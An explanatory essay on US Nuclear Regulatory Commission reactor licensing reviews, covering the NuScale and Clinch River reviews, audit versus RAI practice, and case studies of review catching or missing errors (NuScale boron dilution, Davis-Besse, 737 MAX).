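The NRC was stricter about the US460 from the beginning. Staff first checked a draft of the application and sent NuScale their observations in *Preapplication Readiness Assessment Report* (Smith, 2022). NuScale filed the last part about six weeks later. In March 2023, the NRC declined to docket the application until NuScale supplied missing information (Federal Register, 2023). The NRC said at the time that this information concerned the safety of the steam generators under certain conditions. NuScale responded on 14 July, and the NRC accepted the application on 31 July.

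The application had therefore been with the NRC for seven months before the official review period began. Staff were already working on it, and on 22 March 2023 they issued one audit plan for the missing information and another for the whole review. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, reported that the NRC had finished in just under two years, and Power Magazine gave a similar figure, both counting from acceptance. On that basis, the US460 review took almost half as long as the US600 review, but counting from the filing date, it took about two-thirds as long.

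The staff also decided in advance where to spend their time. As they explain in the NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, the opening chapter of their evaluation, they sorted the plant's equipment into four groups:

| | Matters a lot to overall risk | Matters less to overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | A1: closest review | A2 |
| Not safety-related | B1 | B2: lightest review |

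For B2 equipment, the staff mainly checked that a failure would not disable anything safety-related, and they read only samples of some material. This addresses the complaint that US600 reviewers had not known what mattered. It also makes correct sorting important, because a component put in B2 by mistake gets the least attention. NuScale proposed the categories, and the staff reviewed the risk assessment behind them before using them.

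RAIs remained slow. NRC document numbers include the date the agency assigned them, which gives an estimate of how long answers took. For the first seven RAIs in the NRC's index of US460 questions, all about structures, pipes and components, the gap between request and answer ranged from about four to 13 months. Some of these may be revised answers to questions that NuScale had first answered earlier. Even so, seven such exchanges in a 22-month review show why the NRC would want another way to ask questions.

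### Thirty-seven weeks of audit at Clinch River

The NRC used a single audit as the main channel for its questions about the Clinch River application. The audit began on 14 July 2025, five days after the NRC accepted the application, and ended on 30 March 2026. *Audit Summary for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Audit* (Vivanco, 2026) describes how it worked.

At the start of each week, NRC staff uploaded their questions to a secure site. During the week, TVA posted answers in its electronic reading room or asked for a call to clarify what the staff meant. The two sides also met every week to discuss the questions and how TVA could answer them adequately. Nearly all of this took place online, with a few meetings at NRC headquarters.

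When the staff needed an answer to support their findings, or a change to TVA's safety report, they formally asked TVA to submit it on the docket. TVA did so in seven supplements, roughly one a month from 1 October 2025 to 1 April 2026. The staff sent RAIs only for questions that the audit had not resolved. They extended the audit by a week to deal with some remaining questions.

An audit lets the staff ask more follow-up questions than RAIs do. Suppose the NRC issues an RAI a week after the clarification call and the applicant takes the normal 30 days to answer. One exchange then takes 37 days, so the staff could fit seven into the 259 days of the Clinch River audit if each question depended on the previous answer. With the 60 days that NuScale had asked for, they could fit only three. With weekly audit questions, they could have had dozens of exchanges. They also did not need a manager's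 permission to ask a follow-up question during the audit, whereas they would need it for a second round of RAIs.

TVA docketed answers to 75 audit questions on just three chapters, which cover the site, the design of structures and equipment, and the reactor. Despite the steady weekly rhythm, there was a rush at the end. The last supplement, which arrived two days after the audit ended, contained 28 of the answers, 16 of them about geology and earthquakes.

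Many other questions never reached the docket. The staff numbered their questions on fuel design up to at least 25, but TVA docketed answers to only seven. The staff presumably settled most of the others by reading files or talking to engineers, and may have turned a few into RAIs.

Unlike the public reports on the two Westinghouse audits, Vivanco's summary lists the titles of the files that the staff examined, about 80 in all. They include a calculation of how far hydrogen cylinders must stand from the plant, an estimate of how often the control rods might fail to stop the reactor, the basic input file for TVA's accident calculations, and 1977 General Electric reports on fuel. Outsiders cannot read most of these files, but they can see from the list which subjects the staff looked into.

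### Has the NRC stopped sending RAIs?

The NRC reports its RAIs to Congress every quarter. These are some of the figures for April to June 2026, including requests for confirmation of information:

| Type of application | Issued | Answered | Open at the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating reactors | 69 | 63 | 77 |
| Fuel facilities | 103 | 29 | 161 |
| Spent fuel | 11 | 12 | 11 |
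| Research reactors and isotope facilities | 3 | 0 | 125 |

The zero for construction permits is partly due to timing. The Clinch River audit ended just before the quarter began, and the NRC closed three earlier construction-permit RAIs during the quarter. Another large application, for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas, already had a draft safety evaluation. The NRC accepted two smaller applications, from the University of Illinois and a medical isotope company, only in May and June, so their reviewers had had little time to ask questions.

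The NRC still asks many formal questions, as its 103 requests to fuel facilities show. The 69 for operating reactors are few compared with the 310 licence amendments it had pending for those reactors at the end of June, along with other requests.

RAI counts have also become a poor measure of how much the NRC asks, because they leave out audit questions, whose answers can enter the official record (the docket) just as RAI responses do. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* gives an example from December 2024, about unstable flow in the US460's steam generators. The staff listed items they needed on the docket, such as evidence that, in every case, the plant would reach a temperature limit before the instability began, and an explanation of why the inputs were cautious enough. NuScale (2024) docketed other audit answers that month at the NRC's request.

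### Why Clinch River was so quick

The NRC was faster partly because it had less to decide. A construction permit rests on a preliminary safety analysis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed several matters that TVA still has to settle before it can operate the plant. Besides tests of the natural circulation of cooling water, these include the performance of the isolation condensers, which cool the reactor when it is cut off from the turbine, and the treatment of accidents more severe than those the plant is designed for. The committee also wants to look further at a type of steel-and-concrete construction that nobody has used in a reactor before. The staff had not finished reviewing the topical report on the designer's overall safety strategy, but they decided that the permit did not depend on it.

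TVA's project also built on earlier work. The NRC had approved the site in 2019. The control rods and much of their machinery come from an earlier boiling water reactor, and the fuel has a long operating history. The advisory committee had been reviewing topical reports on the BWRX-300 since 2020, five years before TVA applied. According to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*, TVA will benefit from the work of Ontario Power Generation, which is building the same design in Canada.

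Reuse legitimately makes a review faster, but it also makes the official figures look better than they are. The NRC budgets for topical reports as separate projects, so the 16,500 hours probably don't include staff time spent on them. The NRC's total time on the BWRX-300 must be higher than 16,500 hours, which is itself a little over nine years of work for one person at 220 eight-hour days a year.

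The quality of the application also helped. The advisory committee found the design and preliminary analysis complete enough for this stage, and said this had made the review efficient. It credited TVA for the application's technical detail and for submitting topical reports early. By contrast, NuScale was still designing pipes and testing valves for the US600 after the NRC had accepted its application.

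The effect of the continuous audit is harder to measure because the NRC introduced it alongside the other changes. Reviews of decommissioning and low-level waste, in another part of the agency, offer some evidence that audits help. In *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update*, Kock and Bowman (2025) report that staff there began to use audits more widely, which shortened their reviews by several months and reduced the number of information requests. They do not compare these with similar reviews that lacked an audit, so other factors may also have shortened them. Kock and Bowman also mention that staff use AI tools to look up precedents and compare documents, but they do not estimate the time saved.

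### What the deadlines changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It directed the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months, depending on the type of request, and to adopt shorter ones where appropriate. The NRC still has to write these limits into its regulations, but it has already shortened its milestone schedules by about 47% on average. These are the standard times that a 2019 law requires it to publish for each type of request. For many licence amendments, the scheduled time fell from 24 months to 12.

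The order cannot explain the speed of the US460 review, because the staff issued their final safety evaluation on 22 May 2025, the day before Trump signed the order. Political pressure may still have played a part, since Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing and Camacho describes an agency under pressure from the White House. But the schedule was already much shorter than the one for the US600.

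Reviews of changes to operating reactors were also getting faster before the order. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC began to base its estimates on how long similar reviews had taken. According to Kock and Bowman, the time per review fell by 18% within a year and the hours of work by 6%. Because duration fell three times as much as hours, most of the gain probably came from less waiting. Less reassuringly, hours fell more than duration between 2023 and 2025 in all four categories of request that Kock and Bowman list. In one category, amendments that adopt standard changes to operating rules, duration fell by 18% and hours by 52%. Staff should be able to review standard changes with less effort, so the drop in hours need not mean that they missed anything.

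The NRC did draw up the Clinch River schedule after the order, in July 2025, and allowed about 16 months, within the new limit of 18. The order may well explain the planned length, but it is less clear why the staff finished in 11½ months. In January 2026, Sampson (2026), in *Completion of Review Milestones, Tennessee Valley Authority Construction Permit Application*, told TVA that the draft evaluation was a month early but that the staff were still working to the original schedule and estimate of staff time. Five months later, Vivanco (2026), in *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status*, told TVA that the final evaluation would appear by 30 June, and cut the estimate by 34%.

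Long Mott, also a construction permit application, is a rough comparison. The NRC accepted it two months before Clinch River, and the same deadlines apply, but its reactors use helium instead of water and differ much more from those the NRC knows. At the end of June 2026, the NRC still expected to finish that safety evaluation in November, 18 months after acceptance. Deadlines and political pressure alone should have made the two reviews about equally long, so the difference suggests that a familiar design and a good application saved TVA several months, although the projects may differ in many other ways.

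### Fewer staff and a longer queue

The NRC lost 357 people in the nine months to June 2026, most of them before April, and hired 72. Hiring picked up from April to June, when 68 people left and the NRC hired 55. About 50 student interns started that quarter, and if the NRC counts them as hires, it took on very few permanent staff. It expected to end the fiscal year with about an eighth less staff time than it had budgeted for.

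The totals do not show who left, which matters because an experienced reviewer may remember that an earlier applicant made the same argument and that a test later contradicted it. After the US600 review, the NRC wanted to keep the same reviewers on an application as far as possible. Continuity matters even more in a weekly audit, because the specialists have to be available every week and remember what TVA's engineers told them months earlier.

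The large reactor applications may be getting quick reviews partly at the expense of other work. The number of pending licence amendments for operating reactors rose in every quarter:

| End of quarter | Amendments pending |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 192 |
| December 2025 | 256 |
| March 2026 | 278 |
| June 2026 | 310 |

Licensees submitted more requests than usual early in 2026, and a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 delayed the NRC's work. During a shutdown, however, the agency continues activities set out in the executive order, according to the NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review*. In one case, staff finished an amendment for a fuel facility eight months late, with the licensee's agreement, because they had more urgent applications to review. The NRC still completes nearly all amendments within its new 12-month limit, but that will be harder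 if the queue keeps growing.

### What outsiders can still follow

In private calls about a draft request for additional information (RAI), the applicant is not allowed to test possible answers with the staff. At Clinch River, however, the two sides met every week, mostly in private, and their agenda included how to reach an adequate answer. The NRC's audit rules allow this, and it is efficient. But the public sees only the resulting answer and cannot tell whether the staff rejected weaker ones first.

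To its credit, the NRC docketed the questions together with TVA's answers. The short time for outside review is a greater problem. Vivanco finished the audit summary, which lists the files, on 4 May 2026, well within the 90 days the NRC allows. The final safety evaluation followed 52 days later. A local group that wanted to hire an engineer, find a doubtful calculation and write an objection would have had to work very quickly or follow the monthly supplements from the start.

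Objectors will also get less help from the staff. The NRC's new hearing rules end the hearing file, a collection of the application, the staff's reports and the relevant correspondence that the staff had to compile for the people involved in a case. Most of these documents are in the NRC's public library anyway, but receiving them in one place is useful for someone without a lawyer, especially if the answers are spread over seven supplements.

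The advisory committee's narrower role would not have affected Clinch River, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review every construction permit application for a power reactor. In its Clinch River review, the committee agreed that losing all three isolation condensers at once was highly unlikely, but pointed out that an unexamined interaction between parts of the system had led to that kind of failure at Fukushima. TVA promised that its application for an operating licence would describe how the plant would cope with such a loss. The change is more likely to matter in licence renewals, where the committee would no longer look for such problems in ageing plants.

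But the committee had little time to influence the result. It completed its review at a meeting on 3 and 4 June and wrote its letter on 20 June. The staff issued their final evaluation five days later. The committee supported the permit and did not ask for a reply. If it had found a serious problem, the staff would have had to choose between meeting the date they had just promised TVA and answering the committee properly.

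### Is the work rushed?

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, maintains that speed has not made the reviews less careful. In *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the NRC's announcement of the permit on 29 September, he said that "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like" and described its decisions as "rigorous and credible". Vivanco similarly wrote that the staff had needed fewer hours because they had improved their workflow and cut redundant activities, without reducing the quality of the evaluation.

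This may well be right. An estimate of 25,000 hours is a forecast, and Kock and Bowman say that the NRC's past estimates for operating reactors included too much margin. The US600 review also shows that a long review can waste a lot of time on late answers and repeated work. The advisory committee's support is better evidence than Nieh's assurance, because its members do not work for him and had examined the design themselves. But they concentrated on what was new in the design and did not recheck the 80 files.

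The NRC's incentives now mostly favour speed. For most requests about operating reactors, staff aim to take 15% less time and use 15% fewer staff hours than similar reviews did before. A single 15% cut may remove only waste. But if the NRC sets each new target 15% below the latest results, a review that used to take 1,000 staff hours would get about 520 after four rounds. By then, the cuts could include some checks that used to find mistakes.

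The new fee caps have a similar effect. Once staff have used the hours an applicant must pay for, the NRC bears the cost of any further questions, unless the applicant caused the delay. A conscientious reviewer would ask anyway, but managers may be less willing to approve a question that looks unlikely to change the outcome. The NRC also introduced new performance measures for supervisors in April 2026 and planned others for staff from October. Their effect on reviews will depend largely on whether people get any credit for finding an error that delays an approval.

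At Clinch River, the staff will get a second chance to find anything they missed. TVA needs an operating licence before it can load fuel, and must submit a final safety analysis to get one. By then it will have built much of the plant, so correcting a mistake would cost far more than in 2026. BIC Magazine reports that TVA expects to begin commercial operation in December 2033.

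## What evidence is there that such review catches errors?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of errors that NRC staff catch in the applications they review, at either the old pace or the new one. Three studies of requests for additional information (RAIs) mostly assessed whether the questions were justified, clear and prompt. The other evidence comes from individual cases, which people tend to investigate because something went wrong.

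### What three studies of RAIs measured

In 2017, a team from the NRC's reactor office audited 32 of the RAIs that the office had issued between April and December 2016, usually two from each technical branch. The office was issuing about 25 RAIs a month at the time, each a letter or email that could contain several questions. Team members reviewed RAIs from their own divisions, but not ones they had written, and filled in a questionnaire about each. The work took about 700 hours, or 22 per RAI.

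The team judged the quality and timing of the RAIs satisfactory. Staff had used most of the answers in their safety evaluations. Project managers took an average of nine days to issue an RAI after the clarification call, above the target of five but down from 20 a year earlier. But the team could find only about half of the messages in which reviewers had sent their questions to project managers, and reviewers had usually not kept the draft evaluations with holes.

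The questionnaire covered whether each answer had supplied information missing from the draft, but not whether it had exposed a mistake or changed the staff's conclusion. The team decided that a quantitative assessment would be neither practical nor accurate enough, partly because the sample was small and members interpreted the questions differently. They also disagreed about what made a request for additional information relevant to the application.

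The team also noticed few RAIs needed a second round, and took this as a sign that reviewers had done a reasonably complete review before asking. But staff already had guidance to make every effort to stick to one round, which could also explain the low number.

For its 2017 study, GAO randomly selected licensing actions and licensees from a sample covering every NRC office that issues RAIs, and interviewed both NRC staff and licensees. The licensees were generally satisfied. Their main complaints were that staff sometimes departed from their guidance and that it was hard to tell what the NRC expected in an application. GAO also found that the offices did not specifically track how many RAIs they issued and had no full count for the previous five years, so nobody could calculate what share of the questions had exposed an error. Licensees' accounts are also weak evidence of how well review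 catches errors, since licensees may not know about the errors that staff missed and have little reason to publicize the ones that staff caught.

The third study, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021), covered storage of spent fuel and called the use of RAIs "effective and efficient". The auditors interviewed staff, managers, agency lawyers and industry representatives, and read RAIs and answers from the major vendors. But the performance target they checked was about speed. The division had finished all its safety evaluations within three years in both 2019 and 2020.

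The auditors asked 25 reviewers and project managers whether they would send a request for additional information about a legal requirement that had little effect on safety. Fifteen said yes, six said no and four were unsure. Whether the NRC asks a given question may therefore depend on who reviews the application.

The Inspector General's auditors also reported two findings that bear more directly on errors. Some technical reviewers felt they were not allowed to ask applicants questions. And new branch chiefs, who have to approve every RAI, often had no experience in the fields they supervised. The division had 15 branch chiefs between October 2019 and November 2020. The auditors warned that this could weaken the branch chief's approval as a check.

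### How someone could measure a detection rate

The simplest way to test whether review catches errors is to plant some and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter and colleagues did this with reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They put nine major errors into each of three research papers, and reviewers reported, on average, no more than about three of the nine. Nuclear reviewers have more time and can question the applicant, so they may do much better, but no similar test of them seems to exist. The NRC could run one by planting errors in a copy of an old application and giving it to reviewers who had not worked on the original.

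A regulator could also have two teams review the same files independently. If one team finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six on both lists, the second team has found half of the errors the first team found. It therefore probably finds about half of all errors, so its 10 suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four still in the files. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of error, which is likely when they have the same training and use the same review plan.

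### A catch: the boron in NuScale's reactor

The NRC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards both examined NuScale's US600 design and, between them, found a serious gap in NuScale's analysis.

The gap concerned boron, which is dissolved in the reactor's cooling water to absorb neutrons and help keep the chain reaction shut down. In some accidents, the US600 would cool itself by boiling. Steam would leave the reactor vessel through vent valves and condense on the cold wall of the surrounding steel containment, and the water would flow back in through other valves. Most of the boron stays behind when water boils, so the condensed water would contain almost none. It would collect in the downcomer, the ring-shaped space through which water flows down to the bottom of the core. If a lot of this water entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and perhaps damage the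 fuel.

NuScale originally wrote in its report on long-term cooling that nothing could push a large volume of diluted water into the core. The staff doubted this, and had already asked about a related accident without getting enough information. In an RAI of 29 May 2018, they described how diluted water could return from the containment to the core, and asked NuScale to analyse the worst case and show where the boron would be at each stage.

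NuScale answered in September 2018, replaced that answer in July 2019 and expanded it in November 2019, 18 months after the question. In October 2019, the staff held an audit in Corvallis, Oregon, where NuScale is based. In the November version, NuScale (2019) concluded that boron would build up in the core and said it had found no credible way for a large slug of unmixed, boron-free water to get in.

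The advisory committee was not satisfied, and at meetings in early 2020 its members drew attention to the diluted water in the downcomer. NuScale then wrote an internal report on 27 February about how it had missed the problem, according to the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, a reply to a dissenting reviewer.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had stopped reviewing the application purely chapter by chapter and had picked out topics that cut across several chapters, including boron. In *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026), the committee argued that such a review complements the staff's more detailed work. The boron problem supports this, since it involved the emergency valves, the accident analysis, the operating procedures and the risk estimate. At a later NRC meeting, a committee speaker listed boron dilution among the issues the committee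 had identified. But the staff deserve part of the credit, because they had described the same route for the diluted water 21 months earlier.

#### What NuScale changed

NuScale added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that water containing boron could mix into the downcomer. It also changed the settings that trigger the emergency cooling system. The committee did not accept the first proposals. In April 2020, committee member Jose March-Leuba objected that a new version of the design depended on ten valves working without fail, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

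On 1 June, the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until NuScale had resolved the issue. The staff replied in the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), a letter in the name of Ho Nieh, who then ran the reactor office and now chairs the NRC. They addressed this point in one sentence, acknowledging the committee's viewpoint.

The riser holes help only while the water level is above them. When the emergency valves open, the level drops below the holes, and the water in the downcomer loses most of its boron within a few hours. On 3 June, the committee asked what would happen if operators then pumped in more water to bring the plant back to normal.

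#### A reviewer's dissent

*Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) describes rough calculations that Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, made with several colleagues. If operators sprayed cold water into the top of the reactor vessel, diluted water could fill the whole core in less than a minute. If they flooded the containment instead, it would take about 15 minutes. Lu expected the fuel to fail in the spray case, and he refused to agree to the parts of the safety evaluation that covered these accidents.

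Lu put the frequency of core damage at between one in 3 million and one in 30,000 a year. He assumed that an event would trigger emergency cooling once in 1,000 years, that the water would contain enough boron for the problem to arise a third of the time, and that operators would make the wrong move between once in 1,000 and once in 100 times. Multiplying these numbers gives between one in 3 million and one in 300,000 a year, so his upper figure is ten times the calculated one. He called the once-in-1,000-years figure a minimum, which may explain the difference.

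Lu also tested NuScale's assumption that water in the core mixes completely with the water in the riser above it. When he assumed slightly incomplete mixing, the chain reaction restarted within about 20 hours, even with every control rod in place. NuScale's conclusion therefore depended heavily on this assumption, which is useful to know even if the assumption was correct.

Lu's supervisor agreed that NuScale had recognised the dilution late but rejected his conclusion that the design was unsafe. On mixing, the supervisor cited experiments at a Finnish test facility in which boron was evenly spread above the height where boiling began. On the injections, the supervisor argued that operators would have to take several deliberate wrong steps, and that the NRC does not require applicants to cover such errors in their standard accident analysis. NRC researchers separately calculated by hand that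 one of the injections could possibly cause a sudden surge in power, but only if a pipe broke, control rods failed to insert, emergency valves failed to open, and operators lowered the pressure some other way and then pumped in water too fast.

The supervisor also said that the staff disagreed with parts of NuScale's analysis of small leaks, did their own, and found one case in which the water would fall below the riser holes too early. They accepted the design anyway, because the case combined several worst-case assumptions and the reactor would stay shut down if all its control rods worked.

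The staff had also made NuScale test a more cautious assumption about the disputed mixing, and the calculation showed the reactor staying shut down. Outsiders can't check that result because the public version of the supervisor's reply leaves out the assumption.

#### What stayed open

The committee supported certification in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (29 July 2020). It found reasonable assurance that the reactor would be safe, but it wanted a stronger technical basis for how operators, who would have no way of measuring where the boron was, would recover from dilution without damaging the core. The committee also recommended adding these events to the plant's risk estimate at the next stage, while the staff thought NuScale had dealt with them adequately. According to the NRC, the staff based their final findings on a revision of the application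 dated the same day as the committee's report, and issued them 30 days later.

The NRC excluded three matters from the certification, and recovery from boron dilution was not one of them. It was still partly unresolved, because the staff made no finding on operating procedures, which a future plant owner would have to write. World Nuclear News reported that the staff "acknowledges" the committee's request to review the recovery strategy later.

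That October, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020) described three ways for diluted water to reach the core. March-Leuba knew of no full analysis of any of them. He thought it reasonable to leave that analysis until the rest of the plant had been designed, but not to license a plant before then. In November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020) told the staff that it still disagreed with their response to three of its recommendations on boron.

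According to the NRC, NuScale's next design, the US460, added more holes and slots to the riser and a system that supplies extra boron during emergency cooling. Lu had suggested a device of this kind in 2020, but his supervisor called it unnecessary. The change suggests that NuScale came to see the extra boron as worth having, though it does not prove that the US600 needed such a device, because the US460 is more powerful.

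The case is good evidence that reviewers can notice that an applicant never did a needed analysis, which no sample of existing files would contain. But the staff's RAI and audit were not enough to settle the matter. That also took a separate group of experts who had no deadline to meet for the staff's evaluation and were willing to withhold their support.

### Davis-Besse: written answers that hid the problem

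In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. That August, the NRC sent a bulletin requiring the owners of similar plants to explain in writing, under oath, how they had inspected their lids. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect again by the end of the year or justify waiting. The bulletin worked much like an RAI, although it was not part of an application review.

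FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in spring 2002. In its first answer, it described past inspections without making clear that deposits of boric acid had hidden parts of the lid. The staff kept asking, and in October the company acknowledged that deposits had hidden about a third of the 69 tubes during the most recent inspection, in 2000. It blamed the deposits on leaks from joints higher up. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

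In March 2002, during repairs to the tubes, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold back the reactor's pressure.

An audit of the plant's files would have had the best chance of finding the problem. FirstEnergy had a photograph from 2000 of rust-coloured deposits streaming from openings around the lid. Boric acid is white, so the colour suggested that steel was corroding somewhere. Maintenance records also showed that air filters in the containment kept clogging with rust particles. A reviewer who saw both might have connected them. But NRC inspectors based at the plant already knew about some of these signs, and an NRC task force found in 2002 that the agency had failed to put together the information it had.

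A more precise request from the staff might also have helped, such as one for every photograph of the lid from the past three inspections and an explanation of the rust. The follow-up questions in the autumn did bring out the hidden third of the tubes. But some FirstEnergy employees were willing to mislead the NRC. In 2006, the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency. People willing to lie may do so however precise the question is, although a precise lie is easier to disprove.

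Recalculation would probably have achieved nothing. When the staff estimated the risk of running the plant for seven more weeks, they relied on the inspection results that FirstEnergy had reported, and they were studying cracks in the tubes rather than corrosion of the lid.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had made their decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before acting. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected this criticism and said the decision was based on safety. After its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed managers who had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy the regulator. The NRC later fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine it had ever proposed.

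### The 737 MAX: a safety assessment of an older design

The NRC had false information about the Davis-Besse plant. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, much of the information held by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had become outdated. The FAA was using an old description of MCAS, a flight-control program that automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

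MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could act repeatedly, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off.

According to the Department of Transportation inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided what training pilots needed told investigators that they did not. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. It first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia that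 March, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

If FAA engineers had recalculated the effects of MCAS from the documents they had, they would have used 0.6 degrees and might well have confirmed Boeing's assessment of a design the company was no longer building. Recalculating would have helped only if someone had first checked the inputs against the current software.

With much less effort, the FAA could have asked Boeing shortly before approval to list every change to the flight controls since its safety assessment, and to say what would happen if the sensor failed. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing's information about MCAS was scattered over many documents, and that FAA staff would probably have demanded a closer review if they had fully understood MCAS.

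An audit might have found a simulator test from 2012. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in that test when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react within a few seconds. But an auditor would have needed a reason to request years-old simulator notes on a function that Boeing had described as minor.

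After the crashes, Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS and found it met the requirements. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, told senators in 2020 that both Boeing and his agency had made mistakes, and that people had not understood the full effects of the design changes as Boeing made them.

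Both failures are well known because they ended in accidents. They show how review can fail but not how often, because nobody investigates the thousands of reviews that no accident follows.

### Do applicants check more because they expect questions?

Review may prevent more errors than it catches. A company that expects an NRC specialist to read a calculation has a reason to have another engineer check it first. The NRC staff would never see the mistakes corrected in that check, so counting only the errors that reviewers catch would understate the benefit of review, and a review that finds none may even be a sign that deterrence is working.

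Experiments in other fields suggest that the effect is real. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied about 40,000 Danish taxpayers and sent some of them letters threatening an audit. Those who got a letter reported more income, mainly income that the tax authority could not already see in records from employers and banks. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared randomly inspected workplaces in California with similar workplaces that the state had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, though some of that fall must have come from inspectors finding hazards rather than from deterrence.

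Neither study closely matches a reactor application. An engineer who types the wrong pipe length doesn't know about the error, unlike a taxpayer who hides income. The threat of an audit can make a company look harder for honest mistakes, but the company may still miss them.

Deterrence can also backfire. An applicant may check the topics that the staff usually ask about and neglect the others. It may also rely on the staff to do the last round of checking, as some companies do when they file before finishing the design. FirstEnergy and Boeing both knew that a regulator could question them, but their employees probably thought that nobody would find out, or feared a delay more than a penalty.

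Applicants hold some of the data needed to test whether they check their calculations more carefully when they expect questions from the NRC. Most engineering companies record the errors that their own checkers correct. The NRC could ask for these records and compare the calculations its staff normally audit with those they rarely audit. If companies correct more errors in the normally audited calculations before filing, and fewer errors remain afterwards, expected questions are probably part of the reason. The comparison would not be conclusive, because staff tend to audit the most important calculations, which a sensible company would check more carefully anyway.

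An experiment could separate the two. The NRC could tell a random half of applicants, before they filed, that an outside team would recheck one of their calculations in full. It would then recheck one calculation from every applicant, warned or not. Suppose that 10% of the unwarned applicants' calculations contain a serious error, compared with 5% of the warned applicants'. The NRC would need to recheck about 430 calculations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would be difficult for reactor designs, which arrive a few at a time, but it might be feasible over several years for licence amendments.

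The NRC could make better use of reports it already receives. Plant owners must tell it about errors in their emergency cooling calculations, including errors that were present when the NRC approved the method. Both the applicant's checkers and the NRC's reviewers missed those errors. Someone could sort these reports by the error's age, its size in degrees and who found it. This would give a minimum count of what review had missed for one type of calculation, since it would leave out any errors not yet found.

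## Must every change be reviewed again?

Plant owners replace worn pumps, rewrite procedures and rerun old calculations with newer programs for as long as a reactor operates. If the NRC reviewed each change like a new application, its staff would have little time for anything else. It therefore lets owners make many changes on their own judgement, and tries not to repeat its review of methods and designs it has already approved.

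### The screening rule

Licensees screen their own changes under the NRC regulation *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). A licensee may change the plant or the procedures described in its safety report without prior approval if the change does not require a change to the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise the licensee needs a licence amendment first.

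Suppose a licensee wants to replace both of its auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators if the main pumps fail. The plant's accident analysis assumes that the water arrives within 60 seconds, and the technical specifications require the same. The old pumps take 45 seconds, and the new ones would take 52.

| The licensee needs an amendment if the change would: | Do the new pumps meet this criterion? |
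|---|---|
| 1. Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent | No. They normally stand idle and are no likelier to start by mistake |
| 2. Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | No. Pumps of this type fail about as often as the old ones |
| 3. Make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse | No. Water still arrives within 60 seconds |
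| 4. Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | No. If one pump fails, the other supplies enough water |
| 5. Make a new type of accident possible | No |
| 6. Make it possible for important equipment to malfunction with a new result | It depends on the controls |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the cladding | No. Temperatures and pressures stay within the limits |
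| 8. Depart from a method of analysis described in the safety report | No. The licensee uses the same method |

The new pumps' slower start does not affect whether the licensee needs an amendment, although it looks like the more worrying change. If each pump keeps its old, separate electrical controls, the licensee can go ahead without one. But if the manufacturer supplies both pumps with the same digital controller, one software fault could stop both, and the safety report considered the loss of only one. The licensee then needs an amendment unless it can show that such a fault is very unlikely.

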